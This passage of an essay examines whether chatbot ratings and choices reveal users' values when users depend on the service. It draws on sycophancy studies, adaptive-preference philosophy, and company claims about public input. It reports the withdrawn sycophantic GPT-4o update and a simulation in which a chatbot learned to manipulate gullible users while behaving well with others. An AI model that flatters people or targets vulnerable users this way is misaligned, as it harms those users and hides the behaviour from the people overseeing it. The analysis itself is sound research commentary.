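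What people say they want isn't a perfect guide either. In a survey of about 20 questions, some respondents who asked for truth meant expert consensus, while others wanted to hear things even if they were unpopular. Respondents typically spent 13 minutes on the survey, so they were probably writing down whatever came to mind.

Expertise helps people see differences, but experts' choices can still miss things they consider important. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports 5,168 comparisons in which clinicians chose between two answers and also rated both for safety. In 19.8% of their votes, the answer they chose scored no higher than the other on any safety criterion. Many of these may have been ties, which would make the choice uninformative about safety rather than dangerous. But if a clinician's preference is a poor guide to her own safety rating, the preference of the immigrant who uses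 a chatbot to understand her doctor's letters is unlikely to be a better one, since she uses it because she can't check the answer herself.

### Ratings and flattery

Approval is especially misleading when an answer is about the person rating it. Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it agrees with or flatters people too much. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs up and down. Users in small live tests seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' response and released it. The model then validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started withdrawing it four days after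 the release began.

OpenAI believes that the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was one of several changes that together weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account covers whether people who relied heavily on ChatGPT rated the update differently from other users.

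Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already produced a much worse version of this problem in a simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained a small, now outdated model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by another language model. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about urges such as taking drugs. Some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging these urges, and their background notes hinted that they were gullible or "overdependent on the chatbot therapist". The others were independent and preferred sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the gullible group, the chatbot learned to encourage their urges while behaving properly with everyone else.

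A simulation can't show that any real product does this, but it shows how average ratings could hide the problem, since 98% of the conversations would be fine and the other 2% would still get high ratings. Using another AI model to filter out bad conversations worked in some settings, but in others it led the chatbot to manipulate people more subtly.

Experiments with real people give better evidence of how strongly flattery attracts users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. People whose chatbot took their side came away surer that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were keener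 to use it again. A separate experiment with 804 people and invented conflicts gave similar results. The version published in *Science* in 2026 covers three experiments and 2,405 people.

Later studies mostly support the finding that people like agreement, but suggest it has a limit. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabeled chatbots, one affirming, one neutral and one challenging. A small majority, 54.6%, most wanted to continue with the affirming chatbot, typically because they felt it understood them best or found it easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. The study isn't a fully independent replication, since Cheng and Lee also worked on it.

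Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of the same chatbot on more ordinary tasks, with 200 people discussing policies such as a four-day week and 198 getting feedback on emails. When a simulated user kept insisting on wrong answers, the version told to be objective was still right 81.9% of the time, the standard version 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. Participants nonetheless found the objective version the least respectful and satisfying. They didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the standard one, though, and the final emails were about equally good whichever version they used.

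*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) also found that some ratings rose as answers became mildly affirming and fell when they became gushing. A developer who followed ratings alone would therefore probably end up with a chatbot that agrees a bit too readily, not one that flatters outrageously. That outcome is less alarming than the one in Williams and colleagues' simulation, but harder to notice. Warning users may not help much, since *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed how people saw a sycophantic chatbot but not how it affected their judgement.

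### Thumbs up for worrying conversations

The largest study of real ratings comes from Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues used a model to classify more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The model flagged conversations that could lead users to believe false things, or in which users handed over moral judgements or important personal decisions to Claude. Every type of flagged conversation received a higher share of thumbs up than conversations did on average.

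The researchers also looked at cases where the harm seemed to have happened already. Users who had come to believe something false still gave more thumbs up than average. Users who had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then wishing they hadn't, gave far fewer. The low ratings aren't surprising, because regret was one of the signs the classifier looked for. But they show that ratings can reflect a harm if the person notices it before the conversation ends. Ratings probably miss harms that people discover later, such as when a tenant finds that the boiler is still broken after a week.

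There are good reasons to interpret this cautiously. Sharma and colleagues don't know how the same people would have rated a different answer, and a person in distress may give a thumbs up because Claude was kind to her. Serious cases are also rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. Raw ratings also don't directly determine how a finished model behaves. When the team used one of Anthropic's own reward models to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the share of disempowering answers changed little. That reward model was trained on honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have partly offset the effect of user approval.

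### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), used the story to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. He thought this adjustment happens without the person being aware of it, unlike a deliberate decision to want less. He also asked whether no longer wanting the grapes means that the fox loses nothing by going without them.

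The economist Amartya Sen worried that measuring people's welfare by their satisfaction can make the worst-off seem fine. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent but only 2.5% of widows did, although widows were generally thought to be more deprived. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes women in a desert region of southern India who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme arrived, they apparently didn't see their situation as unhealthy or unjust. Nussbaum concluded that we need a standard that doesn't depend on what people have learned to accept, and proposed a list of things everyone should be able to do and be, starting with living a life of normal length.

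The same kind of adjustment can happen with hardships far smaller than a famine, such as a message limit. Suppose a chatbot explains the immigrant's letters in stilted, slightly confusing Tigrinya. She has never seen it do better, so she no longer expects it to, and she gives it a thumbs up because a stilted explanation is better than none. If the company takes her rating to mean she is content with the chatbot's Tigrinya, it has no reason to improve it.

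The student who picks long answers, by contrast, knows why she picks them. By Elster's account, she hasn't adapted her preferences. She still likes short answers and would choose them as soon as she had a bigger message allowance, whereas the immigrant might need months with a better product before she noticed that the old one was bad. The student's and the immigrant's clicks may be equally misleading about what they would want with better options, but the student's problem would be much easier to detect, since the company could raise her limit or ask her.

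Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), warns that outsiders are too quick to diagnose adaptive preferences in poor people. A woman who eats less than her husband may be trying to keep the goodwill of a household she can't afford to leave, rather than acting on a belief that she deserves less. Khader reserves her version of the term for preferences that are bad for a person's basic flourishing, that formed in bad conditions, and that the person would probably give up if she had better conditions and a chance to think. Even then, Khader wants development workers to treat their suspicion as a reason to talk to the person, not as permission to overrule her.

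The warning applies to anyone who concludes from the tenant's choice that a confident person would have sent the firmer letter. She is behind on her rent, and a friendly letter may be safest with a landlord who could start asking about it. She also knows him better than any developer does. Her limited options explain her choice, but they don't make it a mistake.

### Preferences as a target

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel asks whether an AI system should follow a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were informed and rational, her interests or her values. One advantage of revealed preferences is that we can observe them. But people sometimes want things that harm themselves or others, so Gabriel doesn't think an AI should simply give people what their behaviour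 suggests they want.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues object more broadly in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that preferences leave out people's reasons, and that a single score assumes people can always trade one value off against another. They would rather have an AI meet standards that suit its role, with the people it affects having a say in them. We already judge housing advisers this way, expecting a good one to tell the tenant what her lease entitles her to, whether or not she enjoys the meeting.

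Pairwise choices are particularly weak evidence of what users value. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model people who care about several things. Some of these, such as equal treatment, depend on what happens across many cases. For example, a user may want a chatbot to give women the same salary advice as men, but no single pair of answers can show whether it does. Flanigan and Si also show that when two strongly held priorities conflict, forcing someone to pick an answer can distort what the data suggests about her. A "both are bad" button like the one on Chatbot Arena helps a little because it lets her refuse to choose.

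Defenders of revealed choice can accept much of this and still object that if users' choices don't count as their values, someone else has to say what their values are, and that will usually be the company. The company would then have an excuse to ignore every poor user, by saying they only want something because they're poor. Choices also concern real tasks with consequences, whereas people can say on a survey that they value truth without giving anything up. The economist John Harsanyi thought a person's own preferences should settle what is good for her, except when they rest on factual errors or careless reasoning. Even then, he corrected them by asking what she herself would want with better information.

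The defence works well for deciding how to help the person who made the choice. If the student picks long answers, the chatbot should give her long answers, whatever her reasons. The defence is weaker when the company uses her clicks to train a model for everybody. Most people have no message limit to plan around, and the company can't tell whether her choice applies to them without knowing her reason, which the data doesn't record.

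### When the chatbot changes what people want

The product can also shape users' choices, as their circumstances do. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues gave 2,028 UK adults a chatbot to talk to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal workings to vary its relationship-building behaviour, from cold and formal to very warm. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

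At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the distant ones, by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had fallen to 4 points, as people tired of the relationship-seeking versions and slowly came to like the distant ones more. Meanwhile, they grew more attached. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week on average, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions, though mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Almost a quarter of participants (23.0%) came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one, one more would show this pattern.

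This makes both early ratings and later use hard to interpret. A company that collected ratings in the first week would overestimate how much people would enjoy a warm chatbot a month later. One that waited to see who came back might do no better, because some people return to things they no longer enjoy much. Meta's team, for instance, took second-week activity as a sign that hearts on the first day predicted lasting satisfaction. Kirk and colleagues' results make that inference less safe, though they don't refute it. The warm versions lifted people's mood slightly more than the cold ones right after a conversation, but that boost shrank over the weeks. The warm versions also made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health over the month, so a lasting benefit doesn't seem to explain the attachment.

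In a similar three-week test of sycophancy, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. People still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was about a third of a point weaker on a seven-point scale with the affirming chatbot than with the neutral one. Users of the affirming chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent no less time with other people. These effects are small, but they matter here because the company would see only growing demand for personal advice from its chatbot, and could easily conclude that it was meeting an existing need.

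A chatbot can also change which answers people choose between. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of chats from 38 US students and gave them to several models. The models' personal advice often became more agreeable when they had a memory summary of the user. The increase was 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. The sample was small, and these models are no longer current. But if newer models behave similarly, someone like the translator, with a year of saved history, is comparing more flattering answers than a newcomer would see.

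Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use a mathematical model to explore where this could lead. Let *V* be what a user wants and *M* the assistant's picture of it. If we leave out friends, experience and everything else that influences people, each step works like this:

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha (M_t - V_t), \qquad M_{t+1} = M_t + \lambda (V_t - M_t)$$

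Here α is how strongly the assistant influences the user, and λ is how fast it updates its estimate of her preference. Suppose that when the immigrant first arrived, she wanted only the bare essentials of each letter, or 4 on a ten-point scale of detail. Her English has improved and she now wants 6, but the assistant's estimate is still 4. If α is 0.2 and λ is 0.1, her preference falls to 5.6 in the next step and the estimate rises to 4.2. They eventually meet at about 4.67, two-thirds of the way back to what she used to want. The estimate then matches her preference exactly, and her choices are all consistent with it.

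The numbers are invented, and real people have many other influences. But Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which AI changed people's minds. In one, writing with an opinionated model shifted people's views on policy. In another, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

Most people would call that second change an improvement, so it can't always be wrong for a chatbot to influence what people think or want, as teachers do. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that developers should try to govern this influence, since they can't avoid having it. One of their conditions is that people should endorse the changes on reflection. The translator could test this by rereading her old translations. If she found them fussy, her new taste could reasonably be called her own. If she missed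 writing that way, the company would be wrong to treat her recent clicks as her settled view of good prose.

### What the studies measure

Few of these studies measured dependence, and those that did meant different things by it.

| Study | Evidence | Measure of approval | Measure of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale | 1,500 survey answers and 50 conversations | Choices between answers | None |
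| OpenAI | Live tests in ChatGPT | Thumbs, choices and usage | None |
| Naveed and Fain | 398 people | Respect, trust and satisfaction | None |
| Cheng and colleagues | 1,604 people in the first version | Quality and trust | Only willingness to use the chatbot again |
| Sharma and colleagues | Over 500,000 rated conversations | Thumbs | A classifier's judgement of single conversations |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3,075 people | Choice of chatbot and helpfulness | Inclination to ask AI for advice instead of friends or family |
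| Kirk and colleagues | 3,534 people | Engagement and liking | Sadness at parting, reliance and wanting more while liking less |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | Simulated thumbs | Written into some users' background notes |

Cheng and colleagues put "dependence" in their title, but someone who would use a chatbot again after one conversation may be able to do without it. Kirk and colleagues come closest to measuring dependence separately from approval, and they found that the two moved in opposite directions, but the dependence they measured was emotional attachment. None of the studies tested how people rate a product when they can't afford or find another, as is the case for the immigrant and perhaps for many free users in India.

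These studies don't compare free with paying users either. The experiments gave participants access for the research, so there was no price to compare. Sharma and colleagues' main results pool all consumer conversations. Their classifier did flag users' distress about message limits as a sign of reliance, but some of those users may have been emotionally attached to Claude, while others may just have been unable to pay for a higher limit. A company with billing records could separate the two groups and check whether they rate answers differently.

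### Why weighting can't repair an altered answer

If dependence changes what people choose, a company can't fix the problem by counting the right number of people from each group. In the chatbot example, with 1,000 paying and 1,000 subsidised users, 70% of paying users and 40% of subsidised users pick the short, friendly style. Inverse weighting, which corrects for how many people in each group share their data, gives an overall support of 55%. But if many subsidised users, like the student, pick long answers to save messages, the share of subsidised users who would pick the short style without that pressure might be 60% rather than 40%.

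| | Paying users | Subsidised users | Both groups, weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded support for the short style | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Support without dependence | 70% | 60% | 65% |

The company is looking for 65% and gets 55%. Weighting did its job, since each group counts for exactly half. The error comes from the answers themselves. If group *g* makes up a share *w* of users, records support *q* and would show support *p* without dependence, the error is

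$$\sum_g w_g (q_g - p_g) = 0.5 \times (0.70 - 0.70) + 0.5 \times (0.40 - 0.60) = -0.10$$

Collecting data from all 2,000 users would leave the error at 10 points, as would a citizens' panel with perfect quotas. The company could reach 65% by giving paying users five-sixths of the total weight, but this would leave little weight for the subsidised users, and the company would have to know the right answer in advance to choose that weighting.

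In this example, the data favours the right style, but too weakly. A reward model would put the short style ahead by ln(55/45), or 0.20, when the gap should be ln(65/35), or 0.62. If 55% of paying users liked the short style instead of 70%, the model would pick the wrong style, because the weighted figure would be 47.5% while the figure without dependence would be 57.5%.

To find the missing 60%, the company needs to see what subsidised users would choose in different conditions. It could pick some at random, raise their message limit for a month and compare their choices with everyone else's. This would probably work within days for people like the student, but take longer for the immigrant, who would have to use a better product for a while before she stopped being grateful for a bad one. It may not work at all for the translator, because no change to her plan will undo the past year. The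 company could compare her with translators who have just signed up, but they might differ from her in other ways too.

For someone whose tastes have changed that much, there may be no single answer to what she would want if she weren't dependent on the chatbot. She might have kept her old taste, or grown tired of it anyway. Even for the student, the 65% isn't necessarily the right figure to use. If the company keeps her message limit, she is better off with long answers, and a chatbot trained on what she would like under a better plan would waste the few messages she has. The company could give long answers to people with tight limits without treating their choices as evidence of what everyone else likes.

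## From user feedback to claims about whose values a model follows

AI companies say that feedback tells them what users want and also that users decide how the chatbot behaves, sometimes in the same paragraph. The first claim can be true even if the second is false. Problems with consent, sampling and dependence weaken some of these claims much more than others.

### Applying, informing and deciding

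Coyne describes three roles for people who give feedback. They can apply the designers' views (extension), inform the designers (evidence) or decide for them (authority). He writes mainly about paid annotators, but thinks nearly all of his analysis applies to any method that trains on preference data.

In the extension role, raters judge cases the designers don't have time to judge, and try to answer as the designers would. A designer who disagrees with a rater can overrule her. The company should therefore choose raters who tend to agree with it, ask questions like "Which best fits company policy?" and compare their answers with its own. It can treat disagreement between raters as error.

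In the evidence role, raters know something the designers don't. Sometimes this is a fact, such as whether a chatbot has given the right dose of a medicine. The company should then look for people with the relevant knowledge, ask them what is true and take agreement among them as a good sign. Going with the majority can work very well here. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if an odd number *n* of people judge independently and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

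$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If 101 people are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a chatbot's confident tone misleads people so often that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

Designers may instead want to know what a community thinks, for example whether it finds the swearing in a song offensive. They then need a representative group, or people who know the community well. Removing raters who disagree would throw away the information the designers want. They should also record how people split, not just which side won. Suppose, as before, that seventy of a hundred users pick the friendly draft. If a reward model is trained only on the fact that this draft won, training can keep widening the gap between the two drafts' scores.

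In the authority role, raters settle the question. Their answers count because of who they are, and the designers have a reason to follow those answers even when they think they are wrong. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". The group should be a random or representative sample of the population, and the question should make the stakes clear, as in "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" The company shouldn't test the raters against its own answers or expect them to agree. How to count their votes is a moral question. Majority rule is the usual starting point, and it is easier to accept when people vote on many issues, because those who lose one vote can win another.

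The roles of evidence and authority can be combined. Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund, who thinks people should respect a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because a lottery picks the jurors. Extension can't be combined with authority, since a parliament whose members lost their seats for disagreeing with the government wouldn't really decide anything. Coyne is particularly worried about companies that advertise one role and use another. A company that credits the public with a decision it made itself shifts some of the blame for any harm onto people who had no control over it.

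Most design choices need only the company's authority. Coyne would let designers choose between an excited and a neutral tone, because the product is theirs and its tone affects their reputation. By that standard, a company can make its letters to landlords friendlier without asking anyone's permission. But Coyne thinks designers should seek binding public input on politically controversial questions, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer.

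Ordinary users best fit the role of providing evidence. The tenant with the broken boiler has never seen the company's policy on letters, so she can't apply it, and she doesn't think she is deciding anything for anyone else. But her choice reveals something about what she likes.

### What each defect damages

Coyne doesn't work through what happens when someone pressures, tempts or underpays the people who give feedback. The table applies his three roles to those problems, as well as to missing users and changed tastes.

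| Defect | Extension: applying the designers' views | Evidence: informing the designers | Authority: deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Little damage, because a reluctant rater can still apply the rules, if less carefully | Little if she only has to share; serious if she fears giving the wrong answer | Serious if it affects her answer; less clear if it only makes her take part |
| Undue inducement | Little, unless applicants hide a lack of skill to get the work | Little, unless the reward attracts unusual people or seems to depend on the answer | Serious if the reward depends on the answer; less clear if it doesn't |
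| Exploitation | Little, though badly paid raters may rush | Little, because an underpaid answer can be accurate | Little by itself, but low pay can exclude people who can't afford to take part |
| Skewed selection | None, because the company wants raters who think as it does | Serious for claims about a population; for facts, serious if the missing people know something the others don't | Very serious, because the group's standing comes from being representative |
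| Altered preferences | Little, because a rater's own tastes aren't supposed to count | Serious for claims about what people value; none for claims about what they picked | Little if hardship changed her tastes; serious if the company did |

A company may wrong people and still collect reliable data from them. Meta therefore can't defend its lack of an opt-out by pointing to the quality of the data, and critics who find the policy unfair need separate evidence that the data is misleading.

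Preferences shaped by circumstance can be poor evidence of what a person would otherwise want without taking away her authority to choose. A woman who has lowered her hopes to fit a life of poverty may mislead a researcher about what she would want if she had better options, but that is no reason to take away her vote, since circumstances shape every voter's preferences. The party in power could not claim the same authority from her vote, however, if it had shaped her preferences in order to win it. Similarly, if a warm, flattering chatbot teaches people to want more warmth and flattery, and its maker then says that they chose this, the company has helped create the preferences it claims to be following.

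### Taking part and answering freely

Coyne suggests that annotators can acquire authority if they are a random or representative selection of the population and, probably, if the designers agree to let them decide. Neither condition requires the annotators themselves to have agreed freely. Comparisons with voting suggest that this omission is partly right, though it looks like an oversight given the importance of consent in research ethics.

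Australia fines people who fail to vote in federal elections without a good reason. Some voters turn up only to avoid the fine, and few people think this makes the government illegitimate. Courts also order people to serve on juries. Organisers of citizens' assemblies often pay their members, which makes it easier for people who would otherwise lose a weekend's wages to attend. In each case, the pressure or payment gets people to take part but leaves them free to answer as they like. It can also make the result more legitimate by bringing in people who would have stayed at home.

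Vote-buying is different because the money depends on the answer. The buyer and seller may both be happy with the deal, but everyone else has lost a vote that was supposed to express the seller's own judgement. Something similar could happen with hired raters. Coyne reports that OpenAI tended to turn down applicants for an early project if they agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. That is sensible if the raters' job is to apply the researchers' views. But if OpenAI had then said that the raters decided how the model should behave, it would have been paying people to vote its way.

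Raters may give the answers a company wants even if it never asks for them. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) cites studies in which annotators put what they took to be their clients' expectations ahead of their own views. Hiring more diverse annotators therefore doesn't guarantee more diverse answers. Similarly, a pupil may give a school chatbot a thumbs up to please a teacher who can see the rating.

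Paying people only to take part can still distort a result. US federal law forbids paying people to vote in federal elections, whichever candidate they support. A party that paid only voters in its strongholds could swing an election without telling any of them whom to choose. Requiring users to share their chats or lose access has a similar effect, because it puts the most pressure on people with the fewest alternatives. A freelance translator who depends on the service might agree, while a lawyer who subscribes to three AI services might leave. Compulsory voting also pressures people to take part, but it applies to nearly all adult citizens, and they can vote out the government that keeps it.

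A ballot is also secret, so an Australian who resents having to vote can submit a blank one, but a chatbot company can usually link a rating to an account. The company probably has no interest in punishing the tenant for preferring the firm letter, but it controls a service that dependent users need. If it wanted their answers to carry authority, it would be wise to separate those answers from their accounts.

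In the authority role, then, whether people answer freely matters a great deal, and whether they take part freely matters somewhat less. Someone pressured into taking part has a complaint against whoever pressured them, but other people may still have reason to accept the result if the pressure was roughly equal for everyone and didn't affect the answers.

Consent usually supports authority because it comes from the people who have to live with a decision. The tenant's agreement to share her chats, however free, doesn't show that tenants in another city agreed to let her choose for them. Coyne answers that a random, representative group can have some standing over people who never consented to it. A self-selected group of chatbot users doesn't have that standing, even if every user gladly accepted the terms.

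### Deciding without knowing it

The tenant thinks she is picking a letter, so her choice is more like a purchase than a vote. A voter knows that she is voting, even if she knows very little about tax policy. A supermarket that sells more red apples than green ones has learned what its customers buy and may change its order, but it would be strange to tell the people who like green apples that they had been outvoted.

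The mention of training in its terms gives the company, at most, permission to use her click. That permission doesn't make the click a decision about what other people should get, just as a patient who lets researchers keep her blood sample hasn't helped to set health policy.

A clearer notice wouldn't be enough either. Even if the screen told the tenant that her choice would train the model, she would still be choosing a letter for her own landlord. A lawmaker would have to ask what kind of letter the chatbot should suggest to tenants in general, and the tenant might answer that question differently. She might want a friendly letter for herself because she is behind on the rent, and a firm one for tenants who aren't. To authorise anything, she would have to roughly understand the question and know that her answer would affect others.

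Coyne, more generously, suggests that a company that simply asks annotators which output they prefer could be giving them an opportunity to exercise authority. That seems plausible for someone who knows she is helping to shape a chatbot, but much less so for someone who wants her boiler fixed.

The company also has to intend to follow the answers. Users in small tests seemed to like the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, and OpenAI withdrew it anyway once the problems became clear. OpenAI was right to do so, and it didn't need to ask those users first, because it had treated their ratings as evidence and could set them aside when it had better evidence. If the users had been in the authority role, OpenAI would have owed them an explanation for overruling them.

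### InstructGPT's contractors

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave one of the earliest and most careful accounts of whose preferences a model follows. The model was InstructGPT, which OpenAI built before ChatGPT. In a section headed "Who are we aligning to?", they wrote that it followed the preferences of about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. It also followed the preferences of the researchers, who wrote the contractors' instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. Customers had some influence too, because they supplied the prompts. For most of the project, OpenAI chose its customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees.

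Ouyang and colleagues noted that customers and the public might want different things. A business might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which may not be what those people want. The researchers said they weren't claiming that any of these groups was "the right source of preferences". They also said that no model could match everyone's preferences at once. They wanted only to show that the technique could align a model to a particular group for a particular use.

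Coyne treats this as a case of extension, and the data was good enough for such a small claim. A few dozen people who think like the researchers can reasonably apply the researchers' views, even though they are a poor sample of humanity. The match was imperfect, since the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Usually just one of them judged each comparison, so many disagreements would have gone unnoticed. Coyne also notes that the instructions asked for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" answers without saying whose idea of harm to use. Poor pay would have been unfair to the contractors, but it wouldn't have made the claim false.

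### OpenAI and public input

OpenAI later made much bigger claims. In 2023 it offered grants for experiments in a "democratic process" for setting AI's rules, in which a broadly representative group would debate and "ultimately decide on an outcome" (quoted in Silicon Republic). The invitation to a 2024 event, OpenAI's *Collective Alignment*, called it essential to involve the public in "deciding how AI should behave" to better align models with "the values of humanity". Deciding implies authority, and a group would have to represent humanity to decide on its behalf.

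Confino (2024), in *Sam Altman has an idea to get AI to 'love humanity'*, reported a suggestion by Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI could poll billions of people about their values. In a 2025 interview with Tucker Carlson, Altman said he wanted ChatGPT to reflect a "weighted average of humanity's moral view", according to Fortune (2025). He accepted that nobody could get this balance exactly right. But he also said that he and the board made the final decisions about the chatbot's rules, and that he was the person to hold accountable.

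Those remarks are compatible if the average is evidence and Altman has the authority to decide. But someone has to choose the weights for that average, and that choice determines much of the decision. Counting each person equally would give people in India about four times the influence of people in the United States, while counting each message equally would favour heavy users.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. All could read English, and roughly a third were in the United States. Each participant saw between five and twenty prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and explained the ranking. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour, and the participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about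 political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

It's hard to know what to compare the 80% agreement with. If the figure counts pairs of answers, random guessing would score 50%. The reasoning model had also been trained on earlier data about human preferences, which, as OpenAI acknowledges, probably affected how it read the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the model having already learned what people like.

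The participants' answers went to OpenAI's internal reviewers, who accepted some proposed changes to the rules, postponed others and rejected the rest. Proposed changes to the highest-priority rules were less likely to be accepted. The team did not check with the participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant. This process is consistent with treating the answers as evidence. They are useful evidence because the participants, unlike the tenant, knew that they were judging how a model should behave.

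OpenAI says its methods bring the rules "more closely in alignment to public preferences". This claim is fair for the participants but weaker for the public because, as OpenAI acknowledges, all participants had to read English and the company chose the prompts. Elsewhere, OpenAI says that public feedback of this kind helps "keep humanity in control" of how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped. The thousand participants do not have that control, for themselves or for humanity, because the company may decline their advice.

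*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later OpenAI project, addressed a different weakness in preference data. Its dataset pairs contested prompts with explicit criteria for judging the answers, so researchers can see why a crowd preferred one. Scores based on the criteria also predicted rankings that the team had held back. Asking people for their reasons could improve the evidence by distinguishing someone who likes long answers from the student who picks them because of her message limit, but it doesn't give anyone more power.

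Anthropic has asked the public for principles, which Sana and colleagues later used to test their citizens' panels. Peter and Devlin report that Anthropic adopted only one of these principles in its later models, even though its own list had little in common with the public's, which makes the exercise a consultation rather than a vote. They also discuss "participation-washing", in which a company looks inclusive while using cheap or free labour and giving people no real influence. That label would be too harsh for projects that publish their data and their limits, but it would suit a company that described collecting thumbs-up ratings as democracy.

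### Anthropic's interviews with its users

In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by Claude about their hopes and fears for AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people took part, in 70 languages and 159 countries. Before agreeing, they learned that Anthropic would use their answers for research and might publish them without identifying details. Claude asked people what they wanted and why, so their answers are better evidence of their values than a click is.

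The title refers to people, and Anthropic states plainly in the text that they were active Claude users who already found it worth using. About 23,000 were in North America and 15,000 in Western Europe, together nearly half the total. Around 5,000 were in South Asia, where about a quarter of the world's population lives, and 2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa. The interviewer also asked about hopes before fears, which Anthropic says may have led people to dwell on the positive. People may be more polite about AI when an AI asks the questions, and Claude also sorted the answers into categories.

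Anthropic claims fairly little from the interviews. It says they give it "a sense of what people want from AI broadly" and inform how it builds Claude. This uses the interviews as evidence, and the data can support that use if "people" means Claude users who were willing to talk. It would be a mistake to read the percentages as the views of all Claude users, since Anthropic doesn't say in its main account how many ignored the invitation or how they differed from those who took part.

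Another Anthropic survey gives some idea of how much this matters. Anthropic (2026) commissioned YouGov to question 51,993 Americans, including people who don't use AI, and weighted the results to match the population. When respondents picked their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, 48% included curing diseases. Among the Claude users, only 9.4% mainly wanted AI to solve big problems for society, a category that covers disease, and the most common wish was to do better at work (18.8%). Much of that gap must come from the questions, because the users answered in their own words and Anthropic assigned each of them a single category. Still, a company that assumed everyone shared its users' wishes could easily focus on office work when many people hope AI will help cure diseases.

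The 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home were less worried about every harm on the survey's list and trusted AI companies more. But 74% of them wanted the government involved in AI, close to the 71% of all Americans who did. Heavy users' views can therefore match public opinion on some questions but not others, and a company can't tell which without asking other people.

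In the same survey, about a fifth of the people who worried that AI would leave them unable to think for themselves said they would feel significant disruption if it became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried. These figures suggest that losing AI would significantly disrupt about a quarter of Americans. The people who would be disrupted may have good reason to be less worried, but a company that listened mainly to them would hear less about the risk of dependence than it would from the public.

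Only 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, fewer than for any other institution in the survey. This makes it hard for a company to argue that the public has tacitly agreed to let it make these decisions by using chatbots, though it doesn't prove that companies lack authority over their own products.

### LMArena's votes

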